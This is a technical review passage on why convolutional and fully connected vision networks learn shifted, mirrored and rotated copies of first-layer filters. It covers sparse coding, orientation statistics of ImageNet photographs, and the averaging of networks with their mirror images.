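Ingrosso and Goldt found a task on which local filters appear in a fully connected network without pruning or a penalty on the weights. Their inputs are artificial pictures of 28 by 28 pixels. To make one, they draw a smooth random pattern $z$ from a Gaussian distribution. The covariance of two pixels depends only on the distance between them, and opposite edges of the picture count as adjacent, so all positions are equivalent. They then compute each pixel as

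$$x_{ij}=\frac{\psi(g\,z_{ij})}{Z(g)},$$

where $\psi$ is an S-shaped function and $Z(g)$ keeps the variance of each pixel at 1. With a small gain $g$, the picture stays blurry. A large gain pushes most pixels towards one of two extreme values, which produces patches with sharp edges.

A network with 100 hidden units and a single output learned to tell pictures with small patches from pictures with large ones with more than 98 per cent accuracy. Pixels typically resemble each other over a distance of 2.8 pixels in the first class and 5.6 in the second. About half of the hidden units ended up with large weights only in one small region of the picture, and the other half learned wave patterns that filled the whole picture.

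To measure how local a filter is, Ingrosso and Goldt used the inverse participation ratio,

$$\mathrm{IPR}(w)=\frac{\sum_i w_i^4}{\left(\sum_i w_i^2\right)^2}.$$

If $n$ weights are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is $1/n$. The ratio is therefore 0.0013 for a filter spread evenly over all 784 pixels and 0.05 for one spread evenly over only 20. During training, the ratio rose for the local filters and stayed very small for the waves.

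The local filters were shifted versions of one another. This was clearest in a simpler experiment with 100-pixel rows and 301 hidden units, where the filters' centres covered the whole row. A convolutional network trained on the same task learned a single filter that closely resembled the ones the fully connected network had learned separately at different positions.

The control experiment used Gaussian pictures with the same covariances as the originals but without the sharp edges. The network classified them almost as well, but its filters all became combinations of waves, and none were local. In both sets of pictures, the statistics are the same at every position, so this symmetry can't be enough to produce local copies.

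A simplified model with a single unit shows where the difference comes from. Ingrosso and Goldt split the average change in its weights into two parts, which one can write schematically as

$$\dot w = a\,Cw + b\,\Delta T(w,w,w).$$

$C$ contains the covariances between pairs of pixels, and $\Delta T$ describes the relations among four pixels that the covariances don't determine. When the covariances depend only on distance, multiplying a wave by $C$ changes its strength but not its shape. The first term therefore makes some waves grow faster than others but leaves the filter spread out. For Gaussian pictures $\Delta T$ is zero, so only the first term acts. Sharp edges make $\Delta T$ nonzero, and the second term then concentrates the weights in one place. When Ingrosso and Goldt left out the non-Gaussian part of the model, the filter stayed spread out at every gain.

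Photographs also have sharp edges, so the same mechanism could operate in a network trained on them. Ordinary training may rarely show it because there is too little data. The experiment with rows of 100 pixels used ten million examples, while CIFAR-10 has 60,000 pictures with 3,072 values each. This explanation would fit the finding that filters become more local with more photographs. Ingrosso and Goldt studied only shifts and left other symmetries to future work, so their experiment supports Olah and colleagues' claim about positions, but not about orientations and scales.

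### Mirrored filters in networks trained on CIFAR-10

In *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) looked for mirrored copies of filters to illustrate a theorem about when a symmetric network must have symmetric layers. They trained four-layer fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 pictures, randomly cropped and resized to 14 by 14 pixels. The first layer had 64 filters with 588 weights each.

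That is too few units for complete families of small shifted filters. Placing one edge filter at every second pixel, across and down, would take 49 units, and doing so for four orientations would take 196. Left-right mirroring requires only one partner for each filter, so a small network can have room for every mirror image.

Two of the networks were classifiers and two were autoencoders, which have to reproduce their input picture. For each task, one network applied Tanh after the first layer and the other applied GELU. Tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, and GELU is a smoothed version of ReLU. All four used GELU in the later layers.

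The training pictures included mirrored ones, and in the second half of the 1,000 training epochs Shahverdi and colleagues added a penalty for treating a picture and its mirror image differently. For the autoencoders the full loss was

$$\ell(f(x),x)+\lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(f(x),\,M f(Mx)\big),$$

where $\ell$ measures the error on the task, $M$ mirrors a picture and MSE is the mean squared difference. The strength $\lambda$ was 5. For the classifiers, which should be invariant to mirroring, $\lambda$ was 1 and the outer $M$ was absent. The penalty applies only to the output of the whole network and says nothing about individual filters. Unusually strong weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, made the filters easier to distinguish.

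Shahverdi and colleagues then sorted the 64 filters of each network into categories:

| Category | Relation to mirroring |
|---|---|
| Mirrored | Another filter is its left-right mirror image |
| Mirrored and negated | Another filter is its mirror image with all signs reversed |
| Negated | Another filter is the same pattern with all signs reversed |
| Symmetric | The filter is its own mirror image |
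| Antisymmetric | Mirroring the filter reverses all its signs |
| Other | None of these |

The sorted filters appear in a figure, coloured by category, without a count for each. In the Tanh networks, the filters that encode the symmetry are either symmetric themselves or come in pairs, in which one filter is the mirror image of the other or its negated mirror image. Tanh allows the negated pairs because $\tanh(-a)=-\tanh(a)$. When the input image is mirrored, the two filters swap outputs with reversed signs, and the next layer can handle a reversed sign as easily as a swap. With ReLU or GELU, a negated pair would not be enough.

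To test this without relying on the sorting, they fitted a matrix that predicts a layer's outputs for a mirrored input from its outputs for the original. They fitted it on 100,000 random-noise inputs and tested it on 100,000 others. The table gives the median error as a fraction of the size of the outputs. "Second layer" refers to that layer's weighted sums, before its activation function. Up-down mirroring, which the networks were not trained on, serves as a comparison.

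| Mirroring | Measured after | Autoencoder, Tanh | Autoencoder, GELU | Classifier, Tanh | Classifier, GELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-right | First layer | 0.029 | 0.40 | 0.077 | 0.19 |
| Left-right | Second layer | 0.022 | 0.11 | 0.054 | 0.064 |
| Up-down | First layer | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Up-down | Second layer | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

The Tanh networks are close to equivariant from the first layer on. The GELU networks are much less so until the second layer. This is especially true of the autoencoder, whose first layer handles left-right mirroring only slightly better than up-down mirroring and also contains many negated pairs.

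Both results have the same cause. GELU multiplies its input $a$ by the probability $\Phi(a)$ that a standard normal variable is below $a$. Since $\Phi(a)+\Phi(-a)=1$,

$$\mathrm{GELU}(a)-\mathrm{GELU}(-a)=a\,\Phi(a)+a\,\Phi(-a)=a.$$

For $a=1$, this is $0.84-(-0.16)=1$. If the first layer contains a filter and its negative, the second layer can subtract one output from the other and recover the original weighted sum, as if there were no activation function. Passing values through unchanged is very useful in an autoencoder, which has to reproduce its input, and less useful in a classifier.

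Once the network bypasses GELU in this way, its first two layers compute little more than weighted sums of pixels. The sums for a mirrored picture can be mixtures of the sums for the original, as with steerable pairs under rotation, so the filters don't need mirrored copies. The first layer alone still has a large error because the outputs of each negated pair also contain the sum $\mathrm{GELU}(a)+\mathrm{GELU}(-a)$, which is roughly $|a|$. A matrix that mixes outputs can't generally predict this sum for the mirrored picture. Subtracting one output in each pair from the other removes the sum and reduces the error from 0.40 to 0.11.

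The identity holds for ReLU as well, which suggests a second possible reason for the pairs of opposite sign in AlexNet. The pairs may detect edges of both polarities, or they may together pass some values through ReLU unchanged. The pairs disappear with CReLU, which fits both explanations because CReLU gives the next layer both the positive and negative parts of each filter's output.

These networks show that training can produce matching filters when only the final output is required to be symmetric. They are weaker evidence that photographs alone produce copies, since the mirrored training pictures and the penalty both pushed the networks towards symmetry. Repeating the experiment without either would test whether photographs are enough. The Tanh autoencoder had an error of only 0.15 for up-down symmetry, which it wasn't trained to have, compared with 0.48 for the Tanh classifier. Reproducing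 a picture is the same task when the picture is upside down, so the task itself may have favoured this symmetry. But the fitted matrix can mix filters as well as swap them, so a low error doesn't establish that the autoencoder had learned up-down copies.

### The arithmetic of convolution

InceptionV1's first layer takes in 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers and produces 64 × 112 × 112 = 802,816. A fully connected layer of this size would need a weight for each pair of input and output numbers, or about 1.2 × 10¹¹ weights. At four bytes each, they would take up about 480 gigabytes, while the convolutional layer's 9,408 weights fit into 38 kilobytes.

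Convolution achieves this in two steps. The first limits each output to a window of 7 by 7 pixels, so each output needs 147 weights instead of 150,528, a reduction by a factor of 1,024. The second uses the same 147 weights at all 112 × 112 positions, which reduces the total by a further factor of 12,544. A layer that takes only the first step is locally connected, and its units can learn different filters at different positions.

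Neyshabur compared all three kinds of layer in a smaller network, with windows of 9 by 9 pixels. The table shows the number of weights at InceptionV1's size alongside the accuracy of Neyshabur's networks.

| First layer | Weights at InceptionV1's size | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 120,846,286,848 | 78.63% | 51.43% |
| Locally connected | 118,013,952 | 85.86% | 62.03% |
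| Convolutional | 9,408 | 87.05% | 62.51% |

Most of the gain in accuracy comes from the small windows. Sharing the weights added only 1.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, and on house-number photographs the locally connected network did slightly better than the convolutional one. In a deeper network, sharing added 3.7 points on CIFAR-10. Neyshabur trained the shallow networks for 4,000 passes through the data, with data augmentation, so the unshared filters had many chances to learn the same patterns at different positions.

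Sharing a filter across positions matters more when examples are scarce. Each shared filter in InceptionV1 is trained on 12,544 patches per photograph, or about 15 billion patches in one pass through the 1.2 million training photographs. An unshared filter would be trained on only one patch per photograph, so it would have few examples of any pattern that rarely occurs at its position.

Convolution removes only the copies that differ in position. Suppose a network needs an edge filter in four orientations and two sizes. With separate weights at each of 12,544 positions, it would need 8 × 12,544 = 100,352 filters, one per unit. Convolution reduces this to eight. InceptionV1 still has to learn each rotated, resized or recoloured copy separately, whereas some networks also share weights across rotations.

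In InceptionV1, convolution does not provide even all the shifted copies, because the first layer's stride of 2 skips every other row and column and leaves only a quarter of the possible positions. To cover the rest, the layer would have to learn the same pattern three more times, shifted one pixel right, one pixel down, and one pixel in both directions. Some of the shifted copies that Worrall and colleagues noticed among first-layer filters may therefore be useful, if the networks they looked at also skipped positions.

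## Whether photographs treat all orientations and sizes alike

The usual explanation for rotated and resized copies starts with the training photographs. Written out as an argument, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Turning or resizing a photograph gives another photograph that is equally likely to occur.
2. Turning or resizing a photograph doesn't change its label.
3. Training favours no orientation or size.
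4. A filter that is useful at one orientation and size is therefore just as useful at others, so the layer learns them all.

The first two premises concern the data, and Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025) explain in *To Augment or Not to Augment* why they need separate tests. Baseballs appear in photographs in any orientation, while coffee mugs usually appear with the handle at the side. Turning a mug upside down doesn't change its label, but few people photograph one that way. Handwritten digits are a harder case because a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9. Lawrence and colleagues treat the two as distinct digits, each of which normally occurs only one way up. On that view, rotation still doesn't change the labels and only the first premise fails, but a network that gave the same output for every orientation couldn't distinguish the two digits.

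### Why edges call for striped filters

The argument takes for granted that some filter is useful at one angle. It doesn't explain why that filter should be a striped patch. One explanation comes from sparse coding, the method of rebuilding pictures from a few learned patterns. Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, looked for patterns $w_i$ and coefficients $x_i$ that make the following cost small for a picture $z$:

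$$E=\Big\|z-\sum_i x_i w_i\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_i S\!\left(\frac{x_i}{\sigma}\right).$$

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt picture. The second is a penalty on active units, weighted by $\lambda$, with $\sigma$ a fixed scale. One penalty they used is $S(u)=\log(1+u^2)$. With $\sigma=1$, a single coefficient of 2 gives a penalty of 1.61, while two coefficients of $\sqrt2$, which have the same sum of squares, give 2.20. The penalty therefore favours descriptions with a few strong patterns over those with many weak ones.

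Learning alternates between two steps. For each picture, the method finds the coefficients that minimize the objective function. It then changes the patterns slightly to reduce the average remaining error over many pictures. Describing a short edge takes many coefficients if the patterns are single pixels or waves that fill the whole patch, but only one if a pattern is shaped like the edge.

Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest. After about 400,000 patches, nearly all the patterns had stripes confined to a small area, except the coarsest, which spread further. Together the patterns covered the range of positions, orientations and sizes. The method uses no labels, so a family of orientations can arise without the second premise.

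The patterns came in several sizes because each one covers only a limited range of stripe widths. Their average bandwidth was 1.1 octaves, or a factor of about 2.1 in wavelength. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, attribute this limited range to the shape of natural edges. A perfectly straight, sharp edge has the same position and direction at every level of detail, but natural edges are curved and irregular. Their fine detail runs in slightly different places and directions from their coarse outline, so one filter can't match both.

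Two comparisons indicate that the stripes come from the photographs. When Olshausen and Field trained the same method on artificial pictures made of scattered pixels, it learned single pixels, and when they used pictures made of a few full-width waves, it learned waves, so the penalty alone doesn't produce Gabor filters. The other comparison applied principal component analysis to photographs. This method considers only the correlations between pairs of pixels, and it produced patterns that extended across the whole patch. Randomly shifting the waves that make up a photograph destroys its edges but preserves these correlations, so the components look the same as before.

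Defining a line takes at least three points, so pairs of pixels are not enough. Olshausen and Field generated new pictures from the statistics of a drawing of squiggly lines. Matching the statistics of all pairs of pixels within 8 pixels of each other did not reproduce the lines, but matching those of 3 by 3 pixel blocks did. The fully connected networks that learned local filters from sharp-edged pictures, but not from Gaussian ones, are consistent with this.

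Hadji and Wildes argue that convolutional networks should learn Gabor filters whatever their input. If a picture consists of a single wave, any convolution returns the same wave, perhaps stronger, weaker or shifted, so waves are natural building blocks for convolution. A Gabor filter is a wave that fades out around one point. They cite a 1986 model by Ralph Linsker that developed oriented filters from random noise.

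The argument is weakest in its step from waves to weights. Every convolution has this property, even one with random weights, so the property doesn't single out striped filters. Sparse coding also produced striped patterns from separate patches, without convolution. And the argument doesn't explain why a network should respond more strongly to certain angles, or why rotating the training pictures should change which angles those are.

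### Magnified photographs

Enlarging a photograph gives every stripe in it a longer wavelength. If photographs had most of their contrast at one particular wavelength, an enlarged photograph would look statistically odd. They don't appear to have such a preferred wavelength. Olshausen and Field describe noise with the same amplitude spectrum as natural images as $1/f$ noise, in which the amplitude of a wave is inversely proportional to its frequency $f$, the number of stripes per pixel. The power is the square of the amplitude, so $P(f)=c/f^2$ for some constant $c$. Enlarging the picture by a factor $s$ gives

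$$P'(f)=s^2P(sf)=s^2\,\frac{c}{s^2f^2}=P(f).$$

The frequency $sf$ appears because waves that now have frequency $f$ had frequency $sf$ before the enlargement. The factor $s^2$ appears because enlarging the picture squeezes the same variance into a smaller area of the two-dimensional frequency plane. The two effects cancel exactly, so the enlarged picture has the same spectrum as the original. Stripes between 4 and 8 pixels wide therefore account for as much variance as those between 8 and 16.

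This supports the first premise for size, but only for correlations between pairs of pixels. Noise with a $1/f$ spectrum passes the same test, though it has no edges. Henderson and Serences (2021) give more direct evidence about edges in *Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience with nonuniform training set*. They measured orientations in ImageNet photographs at four scales, with wavelengths from 5 to 50 pixels, and found similar distributions at each.

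Whole photographs are less symmetric, because photographers choose how much of the frame an object fills. Common training methods partly even this out. *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning* (Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used random crops in the same range of sizes as the InceptionV1 team. The smallest crop covers 8 per cent of the photograph's area, so enlarging it to full size magnifies its contents about 3.5 times in each direction. Cropping can also break the second premise. A crop that small may miss the labelled dog and show only grass, but the network is still trained to output "dog".

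Scale-space theory assumes size symmetry instead of measuring it. It specifies how a vision system should behave when pictures change in certain ways, and derives from this that the first filters should be Gaussians and their derivatives. Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, compared these ideal filters with eight patterns that earlier work had extracted from ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. Six of the eight resemble edge filters, one is a blob and one sharpens the picture. A reduced ConvNeXt that used only the eight idealised versions was almost as accurate on ImageNet as one that learned its own filters.

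That is good evidence that the assumptions lead to useful filters, but not that photographs have the assumed symmetries. The eight patterns also summarise all the layers, not just the first, and they are far fewer than a full family of angles and sizes would need. ConvNeXt may manage with so few because it mixes the filters' outputs before its activation function, which lets it combine two edge filters into filters at other angles.

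### Horizontal and vertical edges

Photographs contain more horizontal and vertical edges than diagonal ones. Girshick, Landy and Simoncelli found peaks at these two orientations in a public database of natural scenes. Henderson and Serences found the same in ImageNet, which also includes indoor scenes and manufactured objects. They applied Gabor filters at 36 orientations to all 1.3 million training photographs, after covering the corners and borders with a soft circular mask so that the picture's frame wouldn't count as an edge.

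Horizons, tree trunks and walls probably account for much of this. Whatever the cause, the first premise can't be exactly true for orientation, because turning a photograph by 45 degrees moves its most common edges to the angles where edges are least common.

A quarter turn changes the distribution of edge directions less, since it swaps the two common ones, horizontal and vertical. The distribution would stay the same if horizontal and vertical edges were equally frequent and the two diagonals were too. A half turn leaves the direction of every edge unchanged. These measurements can't reveal any asymmetry under a half turn, because they record how strongly the filters respond but not which side of an edge is bright. Skies are usually brighter than the ground below them, so photographs may well contain more edges with the bright side on top, and a half turn would put the bright side of those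 edges on the bottom.

Left-right mirroring is the safest case. Benjamin and colleagues note that the random mirroring in their training makes the distribution of orientations symmetric around the vertical. If the procedure mirrors each picture half the time, a photograph and its mirror image are equally likely to appear in training, and they have the same label.

### Training on turned photographs

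If the extra horizontal and vertical edges influence what a network learns, rotating its training pictures should also rotate its preferred orientations. Henderson and Serences tested this with VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 layers of weights. They made three versions of ImageNet, rotated anticlockwise by 0, 22.5 and 45 degrees, and trained four networks on each. They applied the circular mask to every picture and left out the usual random resizing and mirroring, which would have altered the statistics they wanted to control. The correct category was among the networks' top five guesses about 60 per cent of the time.

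They then showed each network photographs filtered to contain edges in only one narrow range of directions. Each of the four test sets had 48 pictures for every whole degree from 0 to 179. For each layer they calculated the Fisher information, a measure of how well its outputs distinguish nearby angles:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_i\frac{f_i'(\theta)^2}{v_i(\theta)},$$

where $f_i(\theta)$ is the average output of unit $i$ for edges at angle $\theta$ and $v_i(\theta)$ is the variance of that output. A unit contributes most where its output changes steeply with the angle and varies little between pictures with the same angle. To summarise the bias, Henderson and Serences subtracted the information at a pair of baseline angles from the information near the expected peaks, and divided by the sum of the two. A value of 0 means no bias, and 0.5 means three times as much information at the peaks.

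In the middle and deep layers, networks trained on upright photographs distinguished angles best near horizontal and vertical, while those trained on photographs rotated by 22.5 or 45 degrees did so near directions rotated by the same amount. This bias was similar in size in all three groups. More units were tuned to the directions common in the training photographs, and their tuning was narrower. Untrained networks also had a weak bias towards horizontal and vertical in their deep layers, but at the deepest layer it was only about a fifth of that in the networks trained on upright photographs. The pixel grid and the architecture therefore can't explain most of the effect.

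In the first layer, by contrast, information about orientation was nearly constant across angles in a VGG-16 that others had trained on ordinary photographs, and none of the newly trained groups had a significant bias. This seems to give the first premise only limited support, because the test pictures contained mostly coarse patterns and VGG-16's first filters measure only 3 by 3 pixels. When Henderson and Serences used fine stripes with a wavelength of 4 pixels, a relatively large share of the pretrained network's first-layer units preferred horizontal or vertical. Testing the networks trained on turned photographs with the same stripes would show whether the photographs or the square pixel grid caused this preference.

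A layer can also produce a flat curve without having filters at every angle. As an edge turns, the outputs of two smooth edge filters at right angles vary as $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, and those of their negatives as $-\cos\theta$ and $-\sin\theta$. At each angle two of the four are active after ReLU, and their squared slopes add up to $\sin^2\theta+\cos^2\theta=1$, so a layer with only these four filters would be equally sensitive to all angles.

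Benjamin and colleagues tested VGG16, ResNet18 and a vision transformer, which works largely without convolution. All three were most sensitive to changes of angle near horizontal and vertical, and this pattern was stronger in deeper layers. It disappeared in networks with random weights and in networks whose trained weights were shuffled within each layer. The test stripes had a wavelength of 50 pixels, far wider than a first-layer filter in VGG16, so this experiment also provides little evidence about that layer's fine stripes.

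Benjamin and colleagues retrained some of the networks on photographs turned by 45 degrees. These networks became less sensitive to horizontal and vertical and more sensitive to diagonals, but some of the old bias remained. Some layers are followed by pooling, a step that combines their outputs in small windows, and the researchers traced part of the bias to overlap between these windows. VGG-16's pooling windows don't overlap, which may be one reason the bias turned more completely in Henderson and Serences' networks. The circular mask, which removed the pictures' straight borders, may be another. Pooling comes after the first layer, so it can't directly change what that layer's filters respond to. In a parallel experiment with hues, which have no connection with the pixel grid, the network's sensitivity shifted along with the colours.

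### How frequency affects a filter

A feature that is rarer can still be just as useful when it occurs. Benjamin and colleagues argue that training nevertheless favours common features, because it learns them sooner. They explain this with a network without activation functions that has to reproduce its input. For a single layer that starts from zero, the strength $s_i$ with which the network reproduces pattern $i$ follows

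$$\frac{ds_i}{dt}=V_i(1-s_i),\qquad s_i(t)=1-e^{-V_it},$$

where $V_i$ is the variance of that pattern in the training pictures, $t$ is training time in suitable units, and the patterns are the principal components of the pictures. Every $s_i$ eventually reaches 1. But if one pattern has four times the variance of another, the stronger one reaches 0.9 when the weaker one is only at 0.44. Training that stops at that point leaves a difference even though the network had room for both.

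The calculation covers only linear networks, so the researchers also trained a three-layer ReLU network to sort pictures of stripes into 60 bins by angle. The most common angle occurred three times as often as the rarest. To separate frequency from usefulness, they deleted some of the labels for common angles, so that the whole set of pictures carried equal information about every angle. The network still became more sensitive to the common angles. But it did not learn an angle whose labels carried no information, however often that angle appeared.

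Henderson and Serences' results over time are compatible with this. In a network trained on upright photographs, strong peaks in Fisher information appeared by 50,000 of the 400,000 training steps, before accuracy levelled off. The measured bias was largest at around 100,000 steps and then declined, as expected if the network learned common directions first and the others caught up. But in the deep layers, the peaks were a few degrees to either side of the most common angle, with a dip at the angle itself. A code that maximized information about angle would peak exactly at the most common angle, with Fisher information proportional to the square of each angle's frequency. The networks had many units tuned narrowly to the common angle, and such units distinguish angles best on the slopes of their tuning curves.

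### What approximate symmetry still supports

How close photographs come to being symmetric depends on how much of the picture one looks at. Lawrence and colleagues measure symmetry by randomly rotating half of a dataset and training a classifier to tell which half an example comes from. If rotation changes nothing, the classifier can't do better than 50 per cent. If every example were upright and the rotations were multiples of 90 degrees, the best score would be 87.5 per cent, since a quarter of the random rotations leave the example upright. They found that some orientations were much more common than others in several collections of three-dimensional shapes and molecules.

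People can usually tell at a glance that someone has turned a photograph on its side, so whole photographs would presumably score far above 50 per cent. A first-layer filter covers much less. Suppose a patch reveals only the direction of one edge, and the most common direction occurs three times as often as the rarest, with the same smooth distribution that Benjamin and colleagues used for their stripes:

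$$p(\theta)=\frac{2-\cos2\theta}{2\pi},\qquad 0\le\theta<\pi.$$

Random turns make all directions equally likely, with density $1/\pi$. The best possible classifier then scores

$$\frac12+\frac14\int_0^\pi\left|p(\theta)-\frac1\pi\right|d\theta=\frac12+\frac1{4\pi}\approx0.58.$$

Even with a threefold difference in frequency, it is therefore hard to tell whether a single patch has been rotated. Rotation is easier to detect in a whole photograph, which contains thousands of patches whose small differences add up. So the first premise can be badly wrong for photographs and still be roughly true for the patches a first-layer filter receives.

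Orientation can help a network classify a photograph even when the correct label doesn't depend on it. A ship turned on its side is still a ship, but in upright photographs a long horizontal edge may be the horizon, which makes a ship more likely. A horizontal edge filter can then help with classification in a way that a diagonal one can't. Lawrence and colleagues show that training a linear model on transformed examples can make its predictions worse in such a case, even when the true answer never depends on the transformation. This happens when the model has more parameters than examples and the features lost through the transformation are strongly correlated with those that determine the answer.

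If edges at different angles are only roughly equally likely, there is still reason to expect edge filters at every angle, because diagonal edges are common enough to be worth detecting. But there is no reason to expect the same number of filters at each angle or regular spacing between the angles, and exact equivariance to 45-degree turns would require both. The layer could have several filters near horizontal and vertical and only one or two for each diagonal. If training mirrors pictures at random, the closest matches should be between filters that are mirror images of each other. Copies rotated by 90 degrees should match next best, followed by those rotated by 45 degrees. Counting the matches in a trained layer, with an allowance for the pixel grid, could test this order.

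## Whether symmetric data must produce a symmetric first layer

The argument from photographs can show at most that training favours no direction on average. Suppose that every picture and its mirror image are equally likely in training and have the same label. Training is then as likely to produce a network with mostly filters for edges that are bright on the left as one with mostly filters for edges that are bright on the right. The two kinds of network would balance over many training runs, but each network could still be lopsided.

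One number is enough to show how this can happen. Let $a$ measure how far a network leans to one side, so that mirroring all its filters turns $a$ into $-a$. If the training pictures have no preferred side, the loss must be the same at $a$ and $-a$. Both of these functions meet that condition:

$$L_1(a)=a^2,\qquad L_2(a)=(a^2-1)^2.$$

Training that reduces $L_1$ ends at $a=0$, a balanced network. With $L_2$, the balanced network has the highest loss between −1 and 1, and training ends at −1 or 1, depending on whether the random starting value of $a$ is below or above zero. Symmetric data are compatible with either loss function, so the argument that they must produce a symmetric first layer needs a further fact about networks.

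### The mirrored twin

Bökman and Kahl propose such a fact for mirroring. Their argument compares a convolutional network with a twin:

1. Give a network random starting weights, and give its twin the same weights with every filter mirrored left to right. The twin's start was just as likely as the original's.
2. Train the original on a sequence of pictures and the twin on the same sequence with every picture mirrored. If a picture and its mirror image are equally likely in training, the twin's sequence was just as likely too.
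3. Each training step changes the twin's filters by the mirror image of the change to the original's. After training, the twin is therefore still an exact mirrored copy.
4. Assume that any two networks trained separately on such data match once someone reorders the units of one of them.
5. The original and its twin then match after reordering. The mirrored filters of the first layer are the original filters in a different order, so $WR\approx PW$, where $R$ now mirrors the pixels.

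Steps 1 to 3 are certain, apart from the small mismatch that strides cause in pictures of even width. Step 4 is a conjecture, which Bökman and Kahl take from Rahim Entezari and others' *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (2022). Swapping two units, along with the weights that the next layer gives them, leaves a network's outputs unchanged. The conjecture is that most trained networks belong to a set in which each network's units can be reordered so that averaging the weights of any two networks does not reduce accuracy. The reordering may change only the order of the channels, not the positions of weights within a filter, because moving those could turn any filter into its mirror image and make the claim trivial.

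The argument holds even if only most trained networks belong to the set. If 95 per cent do, then 95 per cent of their twins do too, so at least 90 per cent of networks belong to it together with their twin.

Two smaller gaps remain. First, two networks can average well even if some of their weights differ, because not every weight matters to the outputs. Second, the reordering should undo itself when applied twice, as mirroring does. If the mirrored version of filter A matches filter B, then mirrored B should match A. Bökman and Kahl find this intuitive, but point out that it can fail in a layer with several nearly equal filters.

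From this they conjecture that most convolutional networks trained on images without a preferred side come close to having mirror equivariance built in. They derived this conjecture from one by Entezari and others, and describe theirs as in some sense weaker.

### Averaging a network with its mirror image

To test the conjecture, Bökman and Kahl mirror all the filters of a trained network, reorder its channels to line up with the original, and average the two sets of weights. They find the order by the method of *Convergent Learning*, which pairs channels whose outputs are most alike over the training pictures. If the two networks have accuracies $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ and the averaged network has accuracy $\zeta_{\text{mid}}$, the barrier is

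$$\frac{\tfrac12(\zeta_1+\zeta_2)-\zeta_{\text{mid}}}{\tfrac12(\zeta_1+\zeta_2)}.$$

A barrier of 0 means that averaging costs nothing, and a barrier of 0.1 means that it costs a tenth of the accuracy.

Suppose a layer has two filters, (−1, 0, 1) and (0.8, 0.1, −0.9), each a row of three weights. They are nearly mirror images. Mirroring both and swapping their order gives (−0.9, 0.1, 0.8) and (1, 0, −1), and averaging these with the originals gives (−0.95, 0.05, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.05, −0.95). The new filters are close to the old ones and are exact mirror images of each other. If (−1, 0, 1) were the only filter, it could only be averaged with its own mirror image, (1, 0, −1), which would give (0, 0, 0) and leave the layer without its edge detector.

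The averaged layer is exactly symmetric whenever the reordering undoes itself. Write the average as $V=\tfrac12(W+PWR)$. Since $R^2$ and $P^2$ both change nothing,

$$VR=\tfrac12(WR+PW)=PV,$$

which is the condition for equivariance. The barrier therefore measures how much accuracy a network loses when someone forces its layers to be symmetric. Averaging imperfect copies also makes a channel's outputs vary less than before, so Bökman and Kahl rescale each channel afterwards to restore its usual spread.

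They trained several types of network on CIFAR-10, up to 24 of each type, using VGG11, a classifier with 11 layers of weights. The "mirror difference" in the table is the difference between a network's outputs for a picture and for its mirror image, relative to the size of the outputs. The penalty is an extra loss on this difference.

| Training or design | Accuracy | Mirror difference | Barrier |
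|---|---|---|---|
| No mirrored pictures | 87.9% | 0.41 | 0.050 |
| Mirrored pictures | 90.1% | 0.28 | 0.040 |
| Mirrored pictures, penalty after a fifth of training | 90.2% | 0.13 | 0.013 |
| Mirrored pictures, penalty throughout | 89.2% | 0.063 | 0.0019 |
| Mirror equivariance built in | 89.9% | 0.000001 | 0.0009 |

When the penalty is applied throughout training, the barrier is nearly as low as in the networks with built-in equivariance. The barrier in those networks should be exactly 0, but it is slightly higher because the matching method sometimes pairs the wrong channels. Networks that learn to treat mirrored pictures alike evidently do so with symmetric layers, even though the penalty applies only to their outputs.

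Mirrored pictures alone have a much smaller effect. They lower the barrier to averaging a network with its own mirror image from 0.050 to 0.040, and this barrier typically varies by about 0.005 between networks of the same type. The lower value is still only about a fifth below 0.051, the barrier to averaging two separately trained networks.

These figures cover all the layers together, and the first layer seems to be more symmetric than the rest. Bökman and Kahl show the 64 first-layer filters of two of the networks. In the one trained with the penalty, every filter is either symmetric or has a close mirrored partner. In the one trained only on mirrored pictures, the partners match less closely. When they trained networks with mirror equivariance built into only the first two layers, the barrier was 0.031, compared with 0.040 for ordinary networks, so about three quarters of the ordinary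 networks' barrier appears to come from later layers. This estimate is rough because the barriers vary from run to run.

The ordinary networks contained both symmetric filters and mirrored pairs. The design with built-in equivariance required every filter to have a partner, even if the filter was already symmetric, so one network with this design had two copies of a plain green filter. Bökman and Kahl suggest that this waste could explain why the networks with built-in equivariance were no better than ordinary ones.

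### The same test on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Bökman and Kahl used ResNet-50 networks, most of them trained by others. The first three in the table learned from labels, and the last four learned without them, by methods that train a network to respond similarly to altered versions of the same picture, including mirrored ones.

| Training method | Accuracy | Accuracy after averaging | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
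| Labels, newer recipe | 80.3% | 75.9% | 0.055 |
| Labels, older recipe | 76.1% | 72.5% | 0.038 |
| Labels, older recipe with penalty | 75.4% | 74.5% | 0.005 |
| MoCo v3 | 74.6% | 68.1% | 0.081 |
| BYOL | 70.4% | 62.4% | 0.118 |
| SimSiam | 68.3% | 59.3% | 0.121 |
| DINO | 75.3% | 62.4% | 0.166 |

Averaging two separately trained ResNet-50s lowers accuracy by about 20 percentage points, according to earlier work that Bökman and Kahl cite. Averaging a network with its own mirror image lowers it by 4.4 points with the newer recipe and 2.9 with the older one. Step 4 of the twin argument therefore fails for this network by a wide margin, at least with the reorderings that researchers know how to find, but the conclusion in step 5 nearly holds.

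One possible reason is that a network and its twin always have the same number of channels for each kind of pattern. Two separately trained networks may have different numbers. If one has more channels for fur and the other has more for wheels, no reordering can match all their channels.

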